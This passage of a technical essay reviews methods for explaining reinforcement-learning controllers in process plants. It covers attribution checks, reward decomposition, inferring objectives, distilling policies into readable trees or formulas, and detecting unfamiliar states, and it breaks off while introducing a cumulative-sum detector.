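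The second test is to randomize the network's weights and check that the explanation changes. Engineers should compare the shares with their signs, since Adebayo and colleagues found that unsigned pictures can look alike when the signed values have nothing in common. Bar charts of Shapley values have a particular weakness here. For a controller that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the share with inputs changed independently is

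$$\phi_i=w_i\left(x_i-\bar x_i\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on a reading $x_i$ and $\bar x_i$ is its baseline. The readings furthest from normal tend to get the longest bars, even with random weights. If the chart barely changes in this test, it is mostly a list of abnormal readings, which the alarm system already provides.

Third, engineers can repeat the calculation for nearby states. Slack and colleagues cite research in which tiny changes to an input considerably altered the explanation but not the model's output. Measurement noise changes the inputs slightly at every scan, so an unstable display would keep changing the reasons shown while the valves hardly moved. Sampling-based methods can also give different results for the same state, which engineers can check by running them twice.

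An explanation can be unstable and still faithful. In the pump example, the controller's output reaches its maximum when the level is 2.5 cm low. Between 2.4 and 2.6 cm, the gradient drops from 2 volts per centimetre to zero, and both values are correct. The Shapley value only rises from 4.8 to 5.0 volts. That steadiness is a practical reason to prefer Shapley values to gradients on an operator's screen.

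LIME also allows a check during operation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the computer can measure how well the simple formula fits the sampled outputs and report this to the user. A control-room display could hide the explanation whenever the fit is poor. But a good fit shows only that the formula matches the policy on the sampled states, some of which the plant may be unable to reach.

### What engineers can do with an attribution

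Defenders of attribution can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the methods are useful to engineers. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts it hadn't seen. They used LIME to show that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure alone did not reveal this problem, and the classifier would probably have failed on posts from other sources.

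A plant controller could learn a similar shortcut. If a simulator leaves out the noise on one flow meter, for example, the policy may come to depend on that meter far more than it should. A chart of average shares could reveal this before commissioning. Engineers are better placed than operators to use such a chart because they have time, can choose the baseline, and can follow up a suspicion with a simulator run. The engineers at Yokkaichi, who trained their policy further when its behaviour was hard to explain, were doing this kind of review, whatever tools they used.

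This is a convincing case for using attribution as a debugging tool, but the evidence on faithfulness also limits it. An engineer who sees an odd attribution will look further, and can usually find out with a few simulations whether the controller or the explanation is at fault. But an engineer who sees a reassuring attribution has no reason to check, so an error that the method hides is likely to stay in the controller.

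## Showing which objectives a move serves

An attribution can show that the controller slowed pump 1 in response to level 1, but not what the move is meant to achieve. The purpose matters most when objectives conflict. In the four-tank plant, a move that improves control of tank 1 may worsen it for tank 2, and an operator who knows that tank 2 feeds a sensitive unit downstream may prefer to favor tank 2. Reward decomposition shows these trade-offs by splitting the value of a move among the objectives in the controller's reward.

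### Splitting the value of a move

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the fact that many rewards are already sums of named parts. Kim and colleagues' four-tank reward has three: a penalty for each lower tank's squared distance from its setpoint, and a smaller one for changing the pump voltages. If $r_c$ is the reward for objective $c$, each objective has its own value $Q_c$, calculated like the total value but counting only $r_c$. These values add up to the value of the move:

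$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

The split is only useful if all the parts describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a training method called drQ, which first finds the next move $a^+$ with the highest total value and then adjusts every part towards

$$r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^+),\qquad a^+=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c}Q_c(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), lets each part assume the next move that would be best for that part alone. For the tanks, the value for level 1 would assume pump speeds that suit tank 1, and the value for level 2 would assume different speeds that suit tank 2, although the pumps can't do both. In a grid world, a player trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold assumed that it would go on to collect some gold bars, which it never did.

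Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ learns the correct parts when the computer stores values in a table, but they have no such proof for neural networks. The method also has to compare every possible next move, which is impractical for a pump voltage that can take any value in a range. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues avoid this comparison by updating each part with the next move that the policy makes. They adapted soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trained the four-tank controller. The simplest adaptation performed worse than the original algorithm and matched it only after two further changes to the training.

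Kim and colleagues get the split from a rollout instead. A language model rewrites the reward code to return the three parts separately, and the computer adds up each part over the simulated future. In their example, the controller first reduced the penalty for level 2 and later reduced both level penalties together.

### Comparing two moves

Suppose the four-tank controller can choose between two moves, with the scores below. All are penalties, so the score closest to zero is best.

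| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Pump wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | −4 | −9 | −1 | −14 |
| Move B | −7 | −8 | 0 | −15 |
| A minus B | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Move A scores higher overall because its gain of 3 on level 1 outweighs its losses of 1 on level 2 and 1 on pump wear. Level 2 scores badly under both moves, and slightly worse under A, but an operator who saw only A's bars might think it was the main reason for the move because its bar is the longest. The bottom row, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation, shows why the controller chose A.

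With many objectives, that row becomes too long to read quickly. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens it in two steps. The first finds the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses. Here the losses total 2, so the gain on level 1 is enough alone. The second step shows why every gain in that set is necessary. It removes the smallest gain and finds the fewest losses that would outweigh what remains. Removing level 1 leaves nothing, so either loss would do, and because the two are equal, the method picks the first alphabetically. The screen would then show level 1 as the reason for A and level 2 as the drawback, and leave out pump wear.

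Shortening the explanation helps more when there are more than three bars. Suppose a move has gains of 5, 3 and 1 and losses of 4, 2 and 1. The losses total 7, so the explanation must include the gains of 5 and 3, which total 8. It also includes the losses of 4 and 2, because together they total 6 and would outweigh the gain of 5 if the gain of 3 were removed. The explanation therefore keeps four of the six bars.

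The short form doesn't show how close the decision was. In the tank example, doubling the weight on pump wear would produce a tie, and a small error in any of the estimates could reverse the choice. A display should also give the total difference, because an operator has much less reason to defer to the controller when the decision is close.

Pump voltages vary continuously, so there may be no natural move B. For this case, MacGlashan and colleagues measure an objective's influence by how much its value would change if the move changed slightly. Apart from a constant factor, the influence is

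$$I_c(s,a)=\left\lVert \nabla_a\, w_c\,Q_c(s,a)\right\rVert$$

where $w_c$ is the objective's weight in the reward. Suppose that speeding up pump 1 would improve the score for level 1 by 3 points per volt and worsen level 2 by 2 and pump wear by 1. Level 1 then has half of the total influence. The three effects cancel out, as they should at the best available move when the pump isn't at a limit. An objective with a large penalty that is the same for every nearby move has no influence.

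A plot of influence over time could show an operator when the controller's priorities change. MacGlashan and colleagues tracked influence in a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward dominated most of the robot's decisions, but the penalty for falling took over when it was about to fall into a pit and again when it got stuck.

### Objectives in a process plant

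A real plant's reward may combine steam in tonnes, product purity in per cent and pressure in bar. The weights convert these into one scale, so the bars are comparable but have no physical meaning. Bars in the original units would be easier to understand, but the operator couldn't see which one outweighed the others. A bar labelled "steam" also wouldn't show how much steam the plant will use, because discounting shrinks later amounts. With Kim and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9 and 20-second steps, a penalty five minutes away counts for about a fifth of its full size.

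According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), most process controllers trained by reinforcement learning handle hard limits as penalties in the reward. A multiplier in MPC measures how much performance is lost at the margin by obeying a limit, whereas a penalty lets the controller cross the limit if the gain elsewhere is large enough. A bar chart can show the operator that the controller accepts a loss of 2 on pressure for a gain of 3 on steam. But the chart doesn't show whether that loss is a certain penalty of 2 for a brief, harmless crossing or a 2% chance of a penalty of 100. An operator would want to respond to these very differently, so a safety bar should come with the probability of crossing the limit.

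Some parts of a reward exist only to help training. Engineers add shaping terms, which are small rewards for progress, because a reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping terms for speed and distance almost entirely governed the decisions of a simulated spacecraft close to its landing pad. The crash penalty had little effect, though avoiding a crash should have mattered most at that point. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the same simulation. Soft actor-critic also adds a bonus for random variation in the moves, which becomes another part of the value. A bar for that bonus is no use to an operator, but if the display hides it, the remaining bars may not add up to the total.

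The estimates can also be wrong, and operators will look at them most closely in unusual states, where training provided the least data. The spacecraft's crash term can only be negative, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that its predicted value sometimes drifted above zero after the controller had learned to land. In another simulation, the values had large errors because episodes rarely ended early. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for penalties in the HRA version of the spacecraft and traced them to small early errors that training amplified.

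Engineers can catch some of these errors with simple checks. A positive value for a pure penalty is always wrong, and the computer can flag it. The computer can also log each predicted part and later compare it with the penalties that followed. MacGlashan and colleagues used this comparison to discover that their controller's inputs didn't contain enough information to predict the landing reward. But a plant that rarely has upsets will provide few such comparisons for them.

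### Experiments with reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people with no training in computer science or AI. The participants watched a controller choose what to attack in a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game, the second also saw saliency maps of what the controller responded to, the third saw reward bars, and the fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the controller's choice, then saw the choice with any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the controller made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure the participants' mental models.

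Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The bars also exposed a flaw in the controller, which often predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the values still reflected those hits after the exploration stopped. The eight participants who noticed the problem had all seen reward bars.

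However, better descriptions didn't lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, with no sign that people learned as they went. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Having both displays also slowed people by more than the two displays' separate delays added together, and that group accounted for 63% of the timeouts. The limit was eight minutes per decision after the first, far more than an operator may have in an upset. Prediction is probably the more relevant measure for a takeover, since the operator has to anticipate the controller's next move rather than describe its strategy.

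Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two online studies with 127 and 159 people. Participants had to work out the priorities of simulated cars and Pacman players. Reward bars improved their answers significantly in both studies, but did little for their confidence or satisfaction. The usual worry is the reverse, that explanations raise confidence without improving understanding. As Septon and colleagues acknowledge, the task suited the display unusually well because the bars nearly gave the answer. Participants still had trouble telling similar priorities apart. For a car with a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with reward bars were right about half the time or less.

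Septon and colleagues trained these players with HRA, the method whose parts are based on incompatible assumptions about the future. The bars were faithful in that each player chose the move with the highest total, but they could still give a wrong idea of what would happen next. The researchers asked only about priorities, so their studies wouldn't have detected this.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

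Some controllers have no reward that a display could usefully split. The supplier may keep the reward secret, engineers may have trained the controller to imitate operators, or the reward may consist mostly of shaping terms. Inverse optimal control infers, from the controller's behaviour, an objective that would produce it.

Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, record many runs of the controller around one operating point and describe the plant there with a linear model. They then look for the weights $W_x$ and $W_u$ in the cost

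$$\sum_{k}\left(x_k^{\top}W_x\,x_k+u_k^{\top}W_u\,u_k\right)$$

that make the optimal controller's runs match the recorded ones as closely as possible. Here $x$ is the plant's deviation from its target and $u$ is the move. A large entry in $W_x$ means that the controller acts as if that deviation were costly.

The method was tested on model predictive controllers (MPCs) rather than trained networks, because an MPC's true weights are known. In a system with two variables, the true weights were 0.3 and 0.1. When the MPC looked ten steps ahead, the method recovered about 0.27 and 0.11. When it looked five steps ahead, the method produced 0.01 and 0.04, reversing the ranking of the variables. Even so, these weights reproduced the five-step controller's behaviour better than the true ones did. They would help an operator anticipate the controller, but would mislead an engineer trying to learn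 what its designers specified.

Several objectives can fit the same behaviour, as a single tank shows. Let $x$ be the level's distance from its setpoint and $u$ the change in level that the controller makes, so the next distance is $x+u$. Suppose the controller always halves the distance, which means $u=-x/2$. Each of these objectives leads to exactly that behaviour:

| What the controller minimizes | How far it looks ahead |
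|---|---|
| Squared distance plus squared move, equally weighted | One step |
| The same, with both weights ten times larger | One step |
| Squared distance plus squared move, with half as much weight on distance | Indefinitely |
| Squared departure from a path that halves the distance at each step | One step |

The first two objectives differ only in scale, so behaviour can reveal the ratio of the weights but not their size. The third shows how a wrong assumption about the controller's horizon can also distort the ratio. The fourth puts no penalty on moving the pump. A display based on the first objective would tell the operator that the controller's moves serve to spare the pump, while one based on the fourth would say that they serve to keep the approach gradual. No amount of data from this tank could show which explanation is right.

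The recovered weights also depend on the form assumed for the cost function. Porcari and colleagues also studied a pendulum that an MPC balanced upright, with true weights of 1,000 on its angle and 100 on its speed. When they allowed terms that combine angle and speed, the method put more weight on speed (28) than on angle (12). When they excluded those terms, it put more weight on angle (64) than on speed (49). The version with combined terms matched the recorded motion better, although the true cost function had no such terms.

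These tests used controllers without limits, and limits cause a further problem. In calm conditions, a policy that holds a tank at 18 cm to stay clear of a 20 cm limit behaves like a controller with a target of 18 cm. An operator who mistook 18 cm for the target might see no harm in raising the level to 19.5 cm by hand. Engineers can try to tell the two apart by varying the size of the disturbances in a simulator and checking whether the policy changes the level it holds. However, a policy that learned a fixed safety margin would hold the same level, so it would still look like one with a lower target.

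## Replacing the network with a readable controller

An operator wouldn't need to infer a controller's objectives if its rule for choosing moves were short enough to read. Engineers can try to get such a rule by fitting a surrogate, a simpler controller that imitates the network. It may be a decision tree, a formula or a list of if-then rules. They can show operators the surrogate as an explanation while the network stays in control, or they can replace the network with the surrogate.

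Whether the network or its surrogate controls the plant matters whenever the two disagree. Suppose that in some state of the four-tank plant, the network sets pump 1 to 2.8 volts and the surrogate's rule gives 3.0. If the network is in control, the rule on the screen is false, and an operator who relies on it will expect the wrong pump speed. If the surrogate is in control, the pump runs at 3.0 volts and the rule is true. The plant may then perform worse than it would under the network, perhaps much worse, but engineers can measure that loss on a simulator beforehand.

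### Distilling a network into a tree

Training a simpler policy on a network's decisions is called policy distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distill networks into decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is level 1 below 12 cm?", and end in a move. Their method, VIPER, is a loop:

1. Run the network on a simulator and record each state with the move that the network chose.
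2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong move would be costly.
3. Fit a tree to the training set.
4. Let the tree control the simulator. Record the states it reaches and label each with the move that the network would have made there.
5. Add the new records to the old ones and repeat from step 2. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 4 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes, and these take the plant into states that the network rarely visits. Records of the network's own runs contain few examples of how to recover from there. An older algorithm, DAgger, already had this step. VIPER adds the second step, in which it weights each state by

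$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of following the network from state $s$ and the second term is the value of making the worst available move first. A state where every move leads to much the same result gets almost no weight.

The weighting keeps the trees smaller. For the video game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes (each a question or a final move) for a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), even VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

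Software can also check a tree more easily than a network. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network for a simplified Pong into a tree of 31 nodes, and a checking program found a starting position from which the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The network didn't fail from that position, so anyone using the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had this fault. For a tree meant to replace the network, though, the defect was real. The researchers repaired it by adding a node at the top, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

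Controllers for pumps and valves are harder to distill than one for a paddle with three possible moves. If every branch of a tree ends in one fixed voltage, the pump speed can change only in jumps, and smoother control takes more branches. For a simulated running robot with continuous moves, the tree grew to 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% less than the network. When branches ended in formulas instead, three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart, although that tree imitated a conventional optimal controller.

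### Why a close imitation can still fail

Suppose a tank takes 99 minutes to fill, and the network then opens the drain for one minute to empty it. One surrogate never opens the drain, and another opens it a minute too early. On records of the network's runs, each surrogate matches the network's valve position for 99 minutes in every 100. When they control the plant, the first lets the tank overflow, while the second only empties it slightly more often. The average error doesn't distinguish them because it counts every minute equally. VIPER's weighting would rate the first surrogate much lower, since a wrong valve position does the most harm when the tank is full.

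Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy that closely imitates the expert can perform far worse than one that rarely matches it. In their example, one policy differs from the expert at a single step, which makes it miss a turn and receive no reward. Another differs at almost every step but reaches a different goal with nearly the same reward as the expert's.

A better test is closed-loop fidelity, which compares the plant's path under the surrogate with its path under the original controller. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) includes this comparison in the fitting. Its surrogates are sets of fuzzy rules, such as "if the angular velocity is positive and the angle is neutral, push with this force". A reading can be partly "positive" and partly "neutral", so the surrogate blends the rules according to how well each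 fits the current state.

To explain the controller around one starting state, the method first fits the rules to the controller's moves nearby. It then adds samples from the whole operating range. Finally, it simulates the plant under both the surrogate and the controller and adjusts the rules to bring the two paths together. Yin and colleagues tested each stage on a pendulum balanced on a cart, averaging over 50 starting states:

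| Surrogate | Error in the force | Error in the pendulum's angle during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole range | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| Fitted to nearby moves only | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| With samples from the whole range added | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| With simulated runs compared as well | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

The surrogate fitted only to nearby moves copied the force about 20 times more accurately than the global one. The pendulum's angle still strayed slightly further, because the pendulum soon left the region where the rules fitted. Adding samples from the whole range made the force less accurate but the angle about seven times more accurate, so an engineer who compared only the forces would have chosen the worse surrogate.

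The last stage needs a plant model, so it is subject to the same errors as a rollout. The pendulum's controller also used fuzzy rules, which probably made it unusually easy to imitate with fuzzy rules. The second test used a wheeled robot trained by reinforcement learning to avoid obstacles. The fuzzy surrogates explained 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME's simple formulas. They also had the highest average faithfulness scores, ahead of SHAP, LIME and a third method. But they predicted only the size of the difference between the two wheel speeds, not its sign. Without the sign, a surrogate can't determine whether the robot should turn left or right, so it can't be tested in closed loop.

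The display shows simpler rules than the ones in the table. It replaces the formula at the end of each full rule with a single typical force, so the displayed rules are probably less accurate. The paper's "simulated user" is an imagined engineer working through the explanations. Neither test involved a process plant.

### Readable controllers with no network to copy

Engineers can also search for a readable controller directly. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes how Hein and Labisch did this at Siemens for a simulated stirred tank in which a monomer reacts to form a polymer. The reaction releases heat, and the existing PID controller tended to overshoot the target temperature.

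They used genetic programming, which starts with random formulas, tests them on a plant model, keeps the best and swaps parts between them. The plant model was a neural network trained on data from 100 simulated batches, but the controller itself was a formula. After 100 rounds, the program returned the best formula at each level of complexity. Together with process experts, the researchers chose one with nine elements. The paper gives it in scaled variables. In kelvins, it is approximately

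$$\hat T=T_{-30}+2\,(S-T)-6.5$$

where $S$ is the intended temperature, $T$ is the present one, $T_{-30}$ is the temperature 30 seconds ago and $\hat T$ is the setpoint that the formula sends to the PID controller, within limits of 352 and 365 K.

Suppose the intended temperature is 358 K and the reactor has warmed from 355 to 356 K in the past 30 seconds. The formula gives a setpoint of 352.5 K, so the PID controller acts to cool the reactor even though it is still 2 K too cold. This response is normal near the target and helps to prevent the overshoot. Without the formula, an operator might take it for a fault.

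Anyone can also look for weaknesses in the formula by hand. If the temperature settled completely, $T$, $T_{-30}$ and $\hat T$ would be equal, which is possible only if the reactor is about 3.2 K below the intended temperature. This offset may never cause a problem in the simulated batches, because they last 10 to 40 minutes and the heat from the reaction keeps changing. But an engineer who wanted to use the formula for a long hold at constant temperature would know to correct it first.

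In simulation, the formula reduced deviations from the intended temperature by 34%, 38% and 30% at targets of 358, 362 and 365 K, compared with the PID controller alone. At 352 K the improvement was only 0.3%, because the formula could not output a setpoint below 352 K. Hein and Labisch did not compare it with a neural-network controller, so these figures don't show whether the simpler form performs worse than a network, or by how much.

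The design also makes it simpler for an operator to take over. The formula only adjusts the setpoint of the existing PID controller, so an operator who switches the formula off returns to a controller they already know. The old overshoot comes back, but the operator doesn't have to control the heating and cooling by hand.

An earlier paper, *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017), gives some evidence that searching for a formula directly works better than imitating a network. It compares formulas optimized on a plant model with formulas fitted to copy a good neural network. The optimized formulas did better across three benchmarks, one of them designed to resemble industrial control. A likely reason is that a short formula can't copy everything the network does, and fitting it to the network's moves uses some of its few terms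 on moves that hardly affect the result.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* keeps the operating recipe, a format operators already use. Its recipe for a simulated industrial polymerization reactor has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers. Those for the first phase are the rate at which the feed increases, the reactor's temperature setpoint, two settings of the temperature controller and the total mass at which the phase ends. A neural network sets all of a phase's numbers before the phase begins, and ordinary controllers then carry it out. The operator can read the plan for the whole phase in advance and could continue it after switching off the network.

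The tuned recipes finished a batch more than an hour faster, on average, than a fixed recipe with manually chosen numbers, and they broke no limits in 50 test batches. The researchers also trained 288 networks to control the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 of these completed all 50 batches, and the best one broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through. These poor results suggest that the networks could have been trained better, so the comparison may exaggerate the recipes' advantage. An MPC with an exact plant model was the fastest overall.

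This controller is only partly readable. A network chooses the numbers in the recipe, although the recipe itself, like the Siemens formula, doesn't imitate a trained network. An operator can see what temperature the next phase will run at, but not why the network didn't choose one two degrees higher.

### Should the controller be readable from the start?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that designers of high-stakes systems should build models that people can read instead of explaining ones they can't. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it, so one that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, users don't know whether it is right in the case in front of them. When something goes wrong, engineers also have to troubleshoot two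 models instead of one.

This is a strong argument against leaving a network in control while displaying a surrogate. It is weaker against displays that don't try to reproduce the whole controller. For example, a chart that shows the policy's proposed move beside the move a safety filter allowed can be completely accurate, but it could not replace the policy.

Rudin calls the usual objection, that readable models perform worse, a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more. Plant measurements are also meaningful quantities, but her examples involve making predictions, not choosing control moves that affect the next input.

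Results in control are mixed. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that behaved like a trained network in a car-racing simulator. They report that the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and adapt more easily to new environments. But Bastani and colleagues note that neural networks outperform this approach even at balancing a pole on a cart. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found that no single form of policy gave the best trade-off between readability and performance across tasks. Engineers would therefore have to try several forms on their own plant, because they can't assume that a readable controller will perform as well as the network or that it will perform too poorly to use.

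A tree can also perform well but be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER. A computer can always list the questions that led to a move, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves.

### What an operator could read during an upset

Rudin cites the rule that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. That is a rough guide at best for someone dealing with alarms, and none of these works measured how long operators take to read a controller. The rule still gives an idea of which forms are plausible. The last column assumes evenly balanced trees, so some branches of the real trees will be longer.

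| Controller | To read the whole rule | To read the reason for one move |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens formula | Three temperatures and a constant | The same |
| First phase of the recipe | Five numbers | The same |
| Pendulum's fuzzy rules | Nine rules | Up to nine rules, blended |
| Simplified Pong tree, 31 nodes | 15 questions | 4 questions |
| Pong tree, 769 nodes | 384 questions | About 9 questions |
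| Running-robot tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,878 questions | About 12 questions |

The method needs a fuzzy rule for every combination of terms, so the number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three terms per input, two inputs need nine rules, while the four-tank controller's six inputs would need 729. For the robot, Yin and colleagues kept the readable versions to eight or nine rules by using only the two or three most influential inputs.

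A display could show only the questions that led to the current move, which would make a tree of a few dozen nodes usable, and perhaps one of several hundred. The operator would also want to know what would change the move, and a calculation by Bastani and colleagues could supply this. It finds how far the readings can all shift before the tree might choose a different move, and it took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. If that distance were smaller than the measurement noise, engineers would know that the displayed reasons are unstable.

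During an upset, an operator could probably use a formula with three readings or a decision-tree path of four or five questions. Larger trees are better suited to engineers who have time to check them before commissioning. Even with the shortest formula, the operator still needs a forecast to know when the reactor's temperature will peak.

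## Warnings that the controller is outside its experience

A learned controller, whether a short formula or a large network, produces a control move for any set of readings, even readings unlike anything in its training. The operator can't tell from the move alone whether the readings were familiar. The 2021 plan for the Kawasaki refinery's system called for an "unknown field" message when they were not. The computer needs a separate measure of unfamiliarity to produce this message, and the operator needs to know how to respond to it.

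### Noise, thin data and unfamiliar states

Suppose engineers trained the four-tank controller on a simulator in which pump 2 always sent 30% of its flow straight down. Most setpoints were between 10 and 15 cm, with a few runs at 18 cm. An operator could doubt the controller for three different reasons.

| Reason for doubt | Example | Would more training help? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
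| Process noise | Splashing makes the level 1 reading vary by 2 mm | No | Leave the pumps alone |
| Little training data | The operator wants level 1 at 18 cm | Yes | Raise the setpoint in small steps and compare the level with the forecast after each one |
| A state outside the training data | Pump 2 now sends 40% of its flow straight down | Only if the simulator includes the drift | While the levels are steady, fix the pumps at their present speeds and have the valve checked |

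Bloor and colleagues make a related distinction between random disturbances within a known model and doubt about whether the model is right. A display that combines both into one "uncertainty" figure hides this distinction. An operator could then mistake noise for an unfamiliar state and take over unnecessarily, or mistake the drifted valve for noise and wait for an error that won't average out.

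The right response to an unfamiliar state also depends on where the fault is. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates sensory anomalies, which change what the controller reads, from semantic anomalies, which change how its surroundings behave. If the level 1 transmitter has failed, an operator who takes over and relies on the same transmitter will repeat the controller's mistake. If the valve has drifted, the readings are still correct and the operator can use them.

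### How a computer detects unfamiliarity

One method trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and measures how much their moves differ:

$$u(s)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\pi_m(s)-\bar\pi(s)\big)^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of networks and $\bar\pi$ is their average move. Training makes the networks agree where there is plenty of data, but they can differ elsewhere. In a familiar state, five networks might set pump 1 to 2.7, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.9 volts, a spread of 0.06. In an unfamiliar state, they might choose 1.6, 2.1, 2.8, 3.9 and 4.6, a spread of 1.1. Such a group of networks is called an ensemble. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared three uncertainty methods in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and found that ensembles detected unfamiliar states best.

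But the networks can agree and all be wrong. If the level 1 transmitter fails and reads zero, all five may run a pump at its maximum of 8 volts to refill a tank that is already full, which makes the spread zero. Networks trained on the same simulator also share its errors. A single policy's confidence is no more reliable. Some networks output a range of possible moves, but a narrow range shows only that training settled on a move, and the network may give an equally narrow range in a state that was absent from its training.

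A second method measures the distance between the present readings and the training data. A common formula is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average training state and $\Sigma$ describes how the readings vary and move together. Suppose two level transmitters had a correlation of 0.95 in training. If both read two standard deviations high, the distance is about 2. If one reads a single standard deviation high and the other a single one low, it is 6.3, although neither reading is unusual alone. This would catch the failed transmitter. It could easily miss the drifted valve, because the controller holds both lower levels at familiar values. With hundreds of sensors, the distance may also react to readings that have no effect on the policy.

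A warning that the controller is outside its experience has to measure distance from the controller's training data, not from past manual operation. A learned controller may save steam by running the plant in conditions that operators never used, and a warning based on manual operation would flag the behavior that justified buying the controller.

Prediction error can reveal a change in the plant even when every reading is normal. A model $\hat f$ predicts the next state, and the computer compares it with the measurement:

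$$e_{k+1}=\big\lVert s_{k+1}-\hat f(s_k,a_k)\big\rVert$$

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used prediction error as a warning signal because learned controllers often fit their training environment too closely. In the four-tank plant, the drift from 30% to 40% would make the model's prediction of level 2 wrong by about 5 mm at every 20-second step. The detector must use the uncorrected model, because the offset correction that keeps a forecast curve accurate would remove this error and prevent the warning. The operator also can't tell from a large error whether the valve, the transmitter or the model is at fault.

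Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a stated coverage. Engineers collect $n$ errors that the model made on data it wasn't fitted to, sort them by size, and take the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 errors and $\alpha=0.1$, that is the 90th smallest. If that error is 4 mm, the display draws a band 4 mm either side of the forecast, and the next measurement will fall inside with at least 90% probability.

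The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new error is equally likely to have come at any point in the sequence of old ones. This assumption is already doubtful in a plant, where successive errors tend to resemble each other, and it fails when the plant enters a new kind of state, so the interval is least reliable when the operator most needs it. The 90% is also an average over all conditions. If the plant runs steadily 95% of the time with 92% coverage, coverage during upsets could be as low as 52%.

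*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses a conformal threshold as a detector instead. According to *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), the method trains networks to reconstruct the normal changes from one state to the next and flags changes that they reconstruct badly. Such a test treats normal running as exchangeable and looks for breaches of exchangeability. Its basic guarantee limits false alarms in normal running but doesn't ensure that the detector will notice a particular fault, which depends on how well the networks have learned the plant.

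### Small steps into a new region

A controller that optimizes can leave its training data without making an unusual move. Suppose it finds that a slightly cooler column saves steam, and lowers the temperature by 0.1°C a day. After 100 days the column is 10°C cooler, but no single day's change stands out from the noise. A detector that compares today with last week will miss this drift, and so will one that engineers refit every month on recent data, since each refit makes the latest temperatures normal. The detector's reference data has to stay fixed until someone decides to change it. Optimizers are also more likely than chance to end up outside their training data, because they move towards states that look valuable, including states whose value they overestimate.

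The usual remedy is to add up weak evidence over time. Nasvytis and colleagues use a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

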